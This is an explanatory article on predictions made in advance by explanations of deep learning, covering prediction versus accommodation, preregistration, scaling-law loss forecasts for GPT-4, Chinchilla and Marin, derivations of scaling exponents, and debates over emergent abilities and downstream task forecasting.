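# Predictions made in advance by explanations of deep learning, and how they turned out

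## What counts as a prediction made in advance

Deep learning trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, on large collections of examples. Today's chatbots and coding agents run on such networks. Engineers are much better at training them than anyone is at explaining why the training works or how a trained network arrives at a given output. Researchers have proposed many explanations, most of them for results they already had. In a smaller number of cases, someone used an explanation to predict an experiment's result before anyone had run it.

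*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a theory is emerging, characterized partly by "falsifiable quantitative predictions". Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, think the field is still far from having one. They complain that researchers write at length about trained models but seldom say before training what they expect. The main exception they allow is forecasting how well a language model will predict text, given its size and computing budget.

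### How a network is built and trained

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and puts each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The results are the layer's activations, which feed the next layer. The weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable part. A layer's width is the number of activations it has. The input may encode an image or a sentence, and the output may be a score for each possible label or a probability for each possible next word.

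Most language models also contain attention layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network keeps a separate list of activations for each token. An attention layer moves information between these lists. For the current token, it computes a relevance score for every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up information from the earlier tokens. A layer usually has several units that do this in parallel, called attention heads.

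Nobody picks the weights by hand. They start out random, and training changes them step by step so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The method is gradient descent. At each step every weight w changes by the rule

w ← w − η (∂L/∂w + λw)

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w (the gradient) is how steeply the loss rises as w rises, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The term λw is weight decay. It pulls every weight a little towards zero, so large weights persist only where the training data keep pushing them up.

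A network can reach a low loss by memorising its training data, so researchers measure its performance on examples held back from training, called test data. Test data normally come from the same source as the training data, which makes them in-distribution. Inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs from another kind of camera, are out-of-distribution.

A neural network's computation is all arithmetic, so anyone who has the weights can compute exactly what the network will do with any input. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that this is a perfect explanation of the network but a nearly useless one, because it yields no general principle. Running the network counts as observing it, so a prediction has to come from something shorter than the network, such as a formula,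 an argument about training, or a description of a mechanism.

### Prediction and accommodation

A prospective prediction is a statement of what will be observed, made before the observation and without using it. Accommodation means building or adjusting an explanation to fit results already known. Scientists do this all the time, often rightly, but it can be so easy that the fit is only weak evidence for the explanation.

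Jeffares and van der Schaar give a deliberately silly demonstration using published examples of two much-studied puzzles, double descent and grokking. In double descent, a network's test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network gets larger. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on test data only much later. Jeffares and van der Schaar rounded the networks' weights and counted how many were prime numbers. The count tracked test performance in both cases, although it was computed without the test labels. They also supplied a mock mechanism, in which hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data favour prime weights. This explanation is not credible, but a plot of its fit looks as good as the plots behind serious proposals.

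They call an explanation a narrow ad hoc hypothesis when it is tailored so closely to one phenomenon that it has no reliable implications elsewhere. They would rather researchers use odd phenomena to refine broad explanatory theories. Double descent was useful in this way because it contradicted the bias-variance tradeoff, the textbook principle that beyond some size a more complex model should do worse on new data. They evaluate explanations by practical usefulness rather than truth, and they admit that placing an explanation between narrow and broad is partly a matter of judgement. But they hold that explanations "*must* have predictive power more broadly" than the data behind them, a demand with a long history in philosophy.

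Popper (1957), in *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, contrasted Einstein with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend, and an eclipse in 1919 let astronomers check. If they had found no shift, the theory would have failed. Adler could interpret any case in his own terms, even one he had never seen. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, thought Popper was too quick to reject a theory after one failure, since scientists keep good theories despite many anomalies. He judged whole research programmes instead. A programme is progressive if it leads to facts nobody had expected, as when Halley used Newton's theory to calculate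 a comet's return decades ahead, and degenerating if people invent its theories only to fit known facts.

Neither argument quite explains why the date should matter. A theory that fits a fact fits it equally well whenever the fact was discovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that John Stuart Mill thought fulfilled predictions impressed only the ignorant, and that John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". The philosopher Colin Howson added a counterexample in which someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, notes the share that are black, and proposes that the urn as a whole has about that share. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was derived from them.

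A thought experiment by Patrick Maher counts against this view. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts the hundredth. Another predicts all hundred in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person's last prediction more. Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, while reciting known results is not. Timing then matters as a sign of the method's reliability, a position philosophers call weak predictivism. John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denies that timing matters even here. He thinks the issue is whether the theorist needed the data to fill in a value that the theory had left open.

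The version that suits deep learning best comes from Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. Data contain noise. An explanation with enough adjustable parts will fit the noise along with the pattern, and will then do badly on new data. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when nothing guards against this overfitting. Imagine Penny, who builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie, who builds hers on all of it. If both theories are open to inspection, a statistician can score each by a standard formula,

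estimated accuracy = log Pr(data | best-fitting version) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Once the scores are in, Penny's foresight adds nothing. If the theories or the way they were built are hidden, her success is evidence that she did not overfit.

Readers of published work on neural networks see the final explanation and plot, but seldom learn how many network sizes, measures of success or versions of the theory the researchers tried along the way.

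### What a successful prediction is worth

Some arithmetic shows how much this hidden freedom can matter. Suppose an explanation starts at odds of 1 to 4, meaning a 20% chance of being right. If it is right, a certain result has a 90% chance of appearing. If some rival is right, the chance is 5%. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of those two figures:

(1/4) × (0.90/0.05) = 4.5

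A success therefore moves the odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. A failure would have moved them to about 1 to 38.

Now suppose the researchers saw the result first and could try ten adjustments, each with a 5% chance of fitting by luck. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The ratio shrinks from 18 to a little over 2, and the odds reach only about 0.6 to 1, so the explanation is still more likely wrong than right. This calculation treats the ten attempts as independent. Variants of one idea usually overlap, so the real chance of a lucky fit in ten attempts would be somewhat lower. But real projects may involve far more than ten attempts. With fifty, the chance of a lucky fit is 92%, and the odds hardly move.

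Recording a prediction before the experiment matters because it fixes the number of attempts at one, although the date itself is not part of this calculation. Writing predictions down is therefore not enough if researchers write down ten and report only the one that worked.

### Four questions for each case

Two claims that are both called predictions can differ a great deal in when they were stated, how specific they were, whether they came from a mechanism or a fitted trend, and what the experiment showed.

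The best evidence that a prediction came before the result is that it was registered, meaning recorded in advance with a date or a witness so that others can check the order. A paper is as good as a formal registry if other people later test its prediction.

The least specific predictions say that something exists, more specific ones give a direction, and the most specific give a number. A prediction that some part of the network does a certain thing is hard to refute, because a failed search may have looked in the wrong place. A directional prediction says that some quantity will go up or down. If rival explanations give that outcome an even chance, a correct prediction raises the odds of the explanation in the example above only from 0.25 (1 to 4) to 0.45. A narrow numerical range rules out much more. Popper called it "a typical soothsayer's trick" to predict so vaguely that failure becomes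 almost impossible.

The question about mechanism separates two routes to a forecast, which Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes as deduction from mathematical analysis and induction from observed regularities. A physicist can compute the path of a thrown ball from the laws of motion. Someone else could film a hundred throws, fit a curve and extend it. Both make real predictions, and the second may be just as accurate for ordinary throws. But as Biderman and colleagues stress, a fitted curve can forecast a property without an understanding of what drives it, and it doesn't show where the pattern will stop. Its success supports a mechanism only if the mechanism determined the shape of the curve.

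Describing a prediction's outcome only as "confirmed" often leaves out a lot. The predicted effect may appear at half the expected size, or in small networks but not large ones, and a rival explanation may have implied the same effect.

### Why the order of events is hard to check

A typical theoretical paper on deep learning derives a result and then reports that experiments confirm it. Researchers normally finish writing after the experiments are over, so this order doesn't show whether the derivation came first. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) described a recurrent trend in the field of presenting hypotheses formed after the results as if they had come before. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) notes that hindsight bias can lead researchers to do this unintentionally, because people who know a result easily come to feel that they expected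 it.

The field's habits make this worse. Nguyen observes that AI researchers mostly start from a result they can reproduce and explore from there, and much less often test a stated prediction. Publication rules do little to correct this. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report in *Reproducibility* that AI venues do not require advance registration, and they want journals and conferences to do so.

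Some papers from 2026 do keep records of their predictions, though the records vary in strength. *Natural Ungrokking*, a study of which rules survive a language model's training, committed its predictions to version control (software that logs every change to a file) before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read the data. It also released the frozen document for others to verify. *LawKAN*, a paper on a new type of network layer, shares its dated journal only with editors and reviewers who ask.

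*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models, is an intermediate case. The researchers predicted that group behaviour would change at 0.435 ± 0.03, and stored the prediction in a file with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint that would reveal later edits. They say they kept these records themselves. They also say they computed further predictions after the group experiments, using only measurements on single models. On Worrall's view, those could count for as much as the dated prediction, but readers have less evidence for judging whether knowledge of the group results influenced them.

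The logs also record failed predictions. The *LawKAN* log has 130 entries, of which 83 met their registered threshold and 29 were refuted. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), on what goes wrong when engineers merge models, lists fourteen original predictions, of which seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, so a paper without a log may report one confirmed prediction and leave out others that failed.

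### Predicting the effect of a change and predicting behaviour on new inputs

Suppose researchers decide that one attention head in a language model copies names, supplying "Mary" after "Mary lent John a book, and later John thanked". They can test this by intervening. If they switch the head off (an ablation), the model should stop producing the right name. If they replace the head's activations with those from a sentence about Anna, the model should answer "Anna". Without intervening, they could also predict how the model will behave on new kinds of text, for example that it will keep track of variable names in computer code just as well.

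Interventions are good evidence about causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's 2025 paper on working out the mechanisms inside trained networks, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, includes them in its criteria for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, removing that information must hurt the model's performance, and patching in the wrong information must cause predictable errors. But the paper defines a faithful explanation only relative to a given set of inputs. The steps in the explanation must match the network's activations on those inputs, and the definition doesn't cover any others. For example, if one attention head handles names in English sentences, a different head might handle names in computer code. A forecast about code based on the first head could then be wrong, even though every intervention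 result on English sentences still held.

A person who has watched a model long enough may forecast its answers to new questions quite well without knowing anything about how it works internally.

Some new inputs also test an explanation harder than others. The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares an explanation's fit to known data with a network's score on its training set, and its success on new data with a score on a test set. Some new data are just further observations of the same kind, which the researchers could easily have made earlier. A harder test uses inputs chosen because the explanation should fail on them if it is wrong.

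## Forecasting the loss of large language models from small ones

A company that trains a very large language model can usually do so only once, because the run lasts for months and costs too much to repeat with different settings. Engineers therefore train small models first and use the results to predict how the large one will turn out. They predict the loss best. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that p was typically about e⁻², or 14%.

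### A power law with a floor

The simplest forecasting formula is

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The floor c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, since even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers train several small models with the same architecture and kind of data, varying only the size and the amount of training. They fit a, b and c to the measured losses, then put a larger C into the formula to predict the loss.

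Suppose three runs with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations end at losses of 4.0, 3.4 and 3.0. A floor of 2.2 fits them exactly, because the excess over the floor is then 1.8, 1.2 and 0.8, falling by a third with each tenfold increase in operations (b ≈ −0.18). For a run 10,000 times larger than the third, the excess would be 0.8 × (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.16, so the forecast loss is 2.36. If the third run had ended at 3.02 instead, the best floor would have been 2.36 and the forecast 2.47. Changing one small run's loss by 0.02 therefore changes the forecast by 0.11. Real fits use more runs, which reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

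*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* groups such formulas, known as scaling laws, with Kepler's and Hooke's laws as simple regularities that people found by measurement.

### GPT-4's final loss

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula above to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training started, without using any partial results. The loss was measured on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. According to the report, the fitted curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

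This prediction was a single number from a fitted trend. OpenAI wanted to check that its training setup behaved the same way at every scale. An inaccurate prediction could have meant that the power law had stopped holding or that something had gone wrong in training, so an accurate one was evidence against both.

OpenAI's report includes the formula and a plot in which GPT-4 lies on the extrapolated curve. It gives no figure for the forecast's error, and outsiders can't calculate one. The plot shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and OpenAI didn't release the model's size, its total compute or the test text. OpenAI also didn't disclose how many small runs, test sets or versions of the fit it tried, and readers have only its own statement as evidence of when it made the forecast. The claim is plausible, partly because an open project has since done something similar in public, over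 a smaller gap in compute. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on coding problems, which is harder to predict than loss.

### Dividing a budget between size and data

A forecast from compute alone leaves out how developers choose to divide that compute between model size and training data. The compute for a training run is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so the same amount can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot.

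Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss followed smooth power laws over many orders of magnitude, and concluded that most of any extra compute should go into making the model larger. In their fits, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

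Kaplan and colleagues warned in the paper that their trends would have to break down at some scale, which they could estimate only very roughly. They recommended increasing the amount of data so slowly as compute grew that the loss forecast from compute would otherwise eventually fall below the lowest loss their data law allowed.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and reached different advice: size and data should grow about equally. They estimated the best split in three ways, one of which was to fit

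L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the floor, the second is the cost of having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the cost of limited data. Their company, DeepMind, already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For Gopher the formula gives

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

so the shortage of data costs nearly five times as much as the shortage of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a model a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text, for about the same compute. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens the formula gives

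1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test they ran, scoring about 7 percentage points higher on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. Anyone following the earlier advice would have expected the smaller model to lose, so the prediction was risky in Popper's sense, even though it came from fitting curves, not from a theory of why the curves have their shape.

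### What went wrong in 2020

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which engineers normally lower during a run. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for all its runs and measured losses along the way. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule, which could have distorted the comparison between model size and amount of data.

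Later work mostly points to other causes. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result, then arrived at the 2022 one by correcting three problems. Kaplan's team had not counted the computation in the network's last layer, had used a warm-up period (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) that was too long for small models, and had not adjusted the optimiser's settings to each scale. Changing the schedule, which Hoffmann's team had suspected, turned out not to be essential.

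Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, argue that most of the discrepancy arose because Kaplan's team excluded the embedding parameters (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers) and worked mainly with small models. When Pearce and Song simulated the 2020 analysis using Chinchilla's formula, they got an exponent close to the 2020 one.

Leaving out the embedding table matters more for small models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 512, the table holds about 26 million parameters, as many as eight ordinary layers of that width. In a model the size of GPT-3, it holds well under 1% of the total. Leaving it out therefore changes the parameter count by a factor of two at the small end of the curve and hardly at all at the large end, which changes the slope of the fitted line even though the line still looks straight.

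The 2022 paper had a fitting problem of its own. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered data points from one of its plots and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. The stated error margins were also implausibly narrow. Margins that tight would have needed over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The original fitting program had apparently stopped before it reached the best values. The corrected formula is

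L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The two sets of constants give similar losses but very different advice:

| Constants | Gopher's loss | Chinchilla's loss | Best split of Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 (rounded) | 1.99 | 1.94 | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens |
| Refitted in 2024 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |

After the refit, the recommended model is almost exactly Chinchilla, the one DeepMind built. DeepMind's engineers had chosen its size mainly in line with their other two methods, which gave 60 to 70 billion parameters.

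A formula can fit well and still give bad advice about model size, because the loss barely changes near the best split of compute between model size and training text. Under the refitted formula, a model half of Chinchilla's size trained on twice the text would have a loss only about 0.005 (0.3%) higher. A forecaster could be off by that little in the loss and still be wrong by a factor of two about the best size. Larger mistakes in the split can waste a lot of compute. The same formula implies that a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

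The form of the equation isn't settled either. In *Predictable Scale (Part II)*, Li, Zheng and colleagues propose a different one, Farseer, and report that it fits significantly better than Chinchilla's. A network that is very large relative to its training data can overfit, but Chinchilla's equation implies that, for a fixed amount of text, a larger model always has a lower loss. An engineer who reuses the same text many times therefore can't rely on the equation.

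### Deriving the exponent

A theory that produced the exponents would help to show where the curves should stop applying. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) was an early attempt at one. Real data have many measurements per example, but these may vary in only d independent ways, just as a position on a mountain road has three coordinates but can be specified by the distance along the road. If a network divides this d-dimensional space into N patches and fits a flat piece to each, the patches have width s ∝ N^(−1/d). A flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², so the squared-error loss is proportional to s⁴, or N^(−4/d).

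The theory therefore predicts an exponent of about 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data. This prediction held up well on small artificial problems where Sharma and Kaplan could control d, but it matched language models less closely. Kaplan and colleagues had already measured an exponent of 0.076 for language models, which requires d to be about 53. Testing the theory on language requires a separate measurement of d, and different ways of estimating the dimension of real data can disagree.

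Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the statistics of the text. They consider a model with plenty of parameters and compute but only P tokens of training data. Their argument has three steps.

1. Words far apart in a text are less strongly related than neighbouring words. At a distance of n tokens, the strength of the relation falls roughly as n^(−β).
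2. A sample of P tokens measures any such relation with a random error of about P^(−1/2). The model can learn a relation only if it stands out from this noise, so the useful context extends to n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)) tokens.
3. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to guess. The remaining uncertainty approaches its limit as n^(−γ). Substituting n* for n gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

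The derivation assumes that the model quickly learns to make good use of the context within its reach, so more data helps mainly by extending that reach. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that errors within reach shrank faster than the overall loss.

The researchers then measured β and γ for two collections of text and trained models from scratch on different-sized portions of each. For TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, β was 0.88 and γ was 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141 ± 0.025. Both predictions agreed with the measured loss curves over most of the range examined. The theory also implies that the loss curves for different context lengths will fall onto a single curve when rescaled using β and γ, and they roughly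 did.

This is a better test of a mechanism than a fitted curve, because nobody adjusted the exponent to match the learning curve it was meant to predict. On Worrall's view of prediction, that is what counts. But the inputs are less independent than the phrase "statistics of natural language" suggests, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, including the one trained on the most data. They did this because counting every possible long context is infeasible. Different architectures gave consistent values, which is reassuring. For WikiText, the relation between distant words follows two slopes, and they used the first, which runs to about 32 tokens, because their models' useful context fell in that range. The choice is sensible, but a reader can't tell whether they made it before seeing how well the prediction fitted.

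The theory gives the slope of the curve but not its height or floor, so it can't forecast the final loss of a particular run without further measurements. In its tests, the useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models have context windows of more than 100,000. Others can now test its predictions that shallow networks have worse exponents and that many deep architectures share the same exponent when trained on the same text.

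Other mechanisms can also produce power laws. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found them in models trained on random walks through networks of points, where the data had no explicit power-law structure. Another account derives them from superposition, the packing of many features into few dimensions. Because so many explanations imply a power law, observing one does little to show which is right. Calculating the exponent in advance is a better test, especially for a kind of text where the explanations predict different exponents.

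### Forecasts published before training

Marin began as a Stanford project, and its full-time engineers now work for the non-profit Open Athena. It trains language models in public and posts loss forecasts before its large runs. Outsiders can see the forecast, the code and the loss curve as it develops, so some of the information missing in the GPT-4 case is available for Marin.

Delphi is Marin's first set of models for forecasting the loss of large language models from small ones. The forecast for the largest model, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens, used 300 times less compute than the training run itself. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the information page for a smaller model in the set, reports that the forecast of the final loss was off by less than 0.2%.

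The project then moved to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks and use only a few of them for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a registered loss of 2.252 for one with 129 billion parameters. The actual loss was slightly lower, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the difference within 1%. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that a third model, Snowball, with 67 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, also came within 1% of its target.

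These percentage errors are more significant than they look, because losses vary within a narrow range. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, increasing compute 300-fold to 10²³ operations lowers the loss from about 2.41 to 2.03. An error of 0.2% is about 1% of that improvement, equivalent to misjudging the compute budget by a tenth. An error of 1% is about 5% of the improvement, equivalent to misjudging the budget by a factor of 1.7. These conversions are rough, because Marin's text and architectures differ from Chinchilla's. Still, the Delphi forecast was very good, and the other two were good enough to detect a badly failing run but too coarse to choose between two closely matched designs.

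Marin's engineers also work to make the forecasts come true. Dial explains that the earlier models' evidence of stable training would not have applied to a very different design, so such a design needed a larger advantage to be worth adopting. A scaling law fitted to healthy runs contains no information about training failures, which small changes can cause. In one small model, raising the learning rate of the embedding table by 20% increased the largest spike in its gradient from about 6 times the typical value to about 60 times.

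In August 2026 the project started its largest run, a model with 535 billion parameters. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports that, in preparation, the team trained four models of 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the final compute, and fitted a curve to their losses. The engineers saw abnormal gradients in these smaller runs, so they added a stabilising term to the loss. The public forecast was of the model's score on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts, and was based on runs 300 times smaller. According to Hall, the run was following its predictions by early September. It finished training on its 18 trillion tokens on 5 November.

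This forecast is a weaker test than the earlier ones because the team changed the training after making it. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) called the forecast "a lower bound on performance", because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. The engineers later changed the mix of training text and lengthened the context from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. A final score worse than the forecast would suggest a problem with the scaling law or the training. A better score could mean that the law was accurate and the changes helped, or that the law was too pessimistic. Telling these apart would require another run without the changes.

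## Forecasting what models can do, and sudden jumps in ability

People who build or regulate language models care less about the loss than about whether a model can write working code or help someone break into a computer. The loss is an average over all tokens, and any one ability affects only a small share of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model goes from giving those answers a probability of 1% to giving them 90%, it has learned to add, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045. A loss forecast accurate to 0.2%, like Marin's best, is too coarse to detect that change.

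Answers can even get worse as loss falls. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.30 and the most probable wrong answer 0.25. A larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer (0.92 instead of 1.20) but picks the wrong one.

To forecast a score, researchers therefore need a second curve, from loss to score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common form for the tasks where this works:

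score = a·exp(c × loss) + b

Each task needs its own fitted values of a, b and c.

### GPT-4's programming score

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems with automatic tests, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI found that, averaged over a group of problems,

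−mean of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. For example, suppose the left-hand side is 3.2 for a model with a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and 1.6 for one with a thousandth. These correspond to typical pass rates of 4% and 20%. The quantity halves with each hundredfold increase in compute, so at GPT-4's scale it should be about 0.57, which is a pass rate of 57%.

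OpenAI says it registered its forecasts of GPT-4's performance before training ended, using only information available before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. The published plot covers the third-easiest bucket, where GPT-4's result matched the forecast. OpenAI describes the other five forecasts as almost as good, with the main exception being the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

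OpenAI doesn't explain the miss. It may have happened because the formula, unlike the loss formula, has no floor, so it implies that pass rates approach 100% as compute grows. If a few easy problems have unclear instructions, or a strong model still makes occasional mistakes, the formula will be too optimistic where pass rates are already high.

These were numerical forecasts over a large gap in compute, and OpenAI disclosed a failure, which adds to their credibility. But it published no error figures and only one of the six plots. It also forecast the mean logarithm of the pass rate, while the score people usually quote is the average pass rate, which was 67% for GPT-4. Two problems with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean logarithm as two with pass rates of 0.3, but the first pair averages 50% and the second 30%. OpenAI also fitted the curve only to problems that every model in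 the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, so the method works for an ability that small models already have in a weak form.

In 2024, Meta forecast how accurately its largest Llama 3 model would answer ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It used small models to predict the large model's loss on the correct answers, then converted that loss into accuracy. The second step needed less extrapolation because Meta could also use its older Llama 2 models. Meta reported that the forecast was only slightly too low, although the small models had about four orders of magnitude less compute. It showed this forecast for only one of the many benchmarks it ran, so we can't tell how the method would have done on the others.

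### A trend that reversed

The GPT-4 report also includes a task where extending the trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The task, Hindsight Neglect, was an entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. If a woman accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 in return for a 10% chance of winning $5, and happens to win, the correct answer is still no. The prompt begins with solved examples in which sensible bets win and foolish ones lose, so a model whose answers depend only on the outcome gets all the examples right and the final question wrong.

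Accuracy on this task fell with scale among OpenAI's earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI listed the task among the capabilities that "remain hard to predict".

A plausible explanation is that medium-sized models are better than small ones at picking up the misleading pattern in the examples, and that still larger models can also work out the odds. But because this explanation allows for both a fall and a rise in performance, it can fit almost any curve. Predicting the reversal would have required specifying the model size at which the second ability outweighs the first.

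### Whether the jumps come from the metric

On some tasks, forecasters can't extrapolate from smaller models because those models all score at the level of guessing. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that models showed no sign of below a certain scale but that improved quickly above it. They called these abilities emergent. They compared models of different scales, not stages of a single training run, where abrupt changes also occur.

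In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored answers. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens, each independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Chance of ten right in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
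| 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The first column rises in equal steps, but nearly all the improvement in the last column comes at the end. A model in the top row would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, the same as a model with no ability. Taking logarithms removes the distortion, since the logarithm of p¹⁰ is ten times the logarithm of p. OpenAI's HumanEval formula also uses logarithms, and it was used with enough attempts to measure very low pass rates.

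If Schaeffer's team is right about a task, scoring the same models on a continuous scale should show gradual improvement instead of a jump. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested this by measuring the probability each model gave to the correct answer on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The jumps remained. Both tests are multiple-choice, so the answer can be a single letter and the ten-token arithmetic hardly applies.

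Snell and colleagues also object that the all-or-nothing score is often what matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a regulator will want to know whether a model can complete a dangerous task, not how much of each step it gets right. This objection is compatible with Schaeffer's argument. When a jump comes from multiplying many per-token probabilities, a forecaster can extend their smooth trend and calculate when the score will rise sharply. Forecasting is harder when even the continuous measure is flat at first. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of what researchers can learn from small training runs, concludes that a careful choice of metric reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it.

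### How often the trends are regular

To check how common regular trends are, Lourie and colleagues took 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling and plotted each task's score against loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit the simple formula. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The text used to measure the loss and the details of the test also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. Which collection looked better depended on whether they measured the loss on ordinary web pages or on computer code. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences.

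These results describe how regular the curves look after the fact, so the 28 irregular curves out of 46 are not failed forecasts. The 39% also depends on which models are tested. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but it showed one in another study with a wider range. Still, a forecaster who hasn't checked a benchmark's curve has no good reason to expect the formula to hold.

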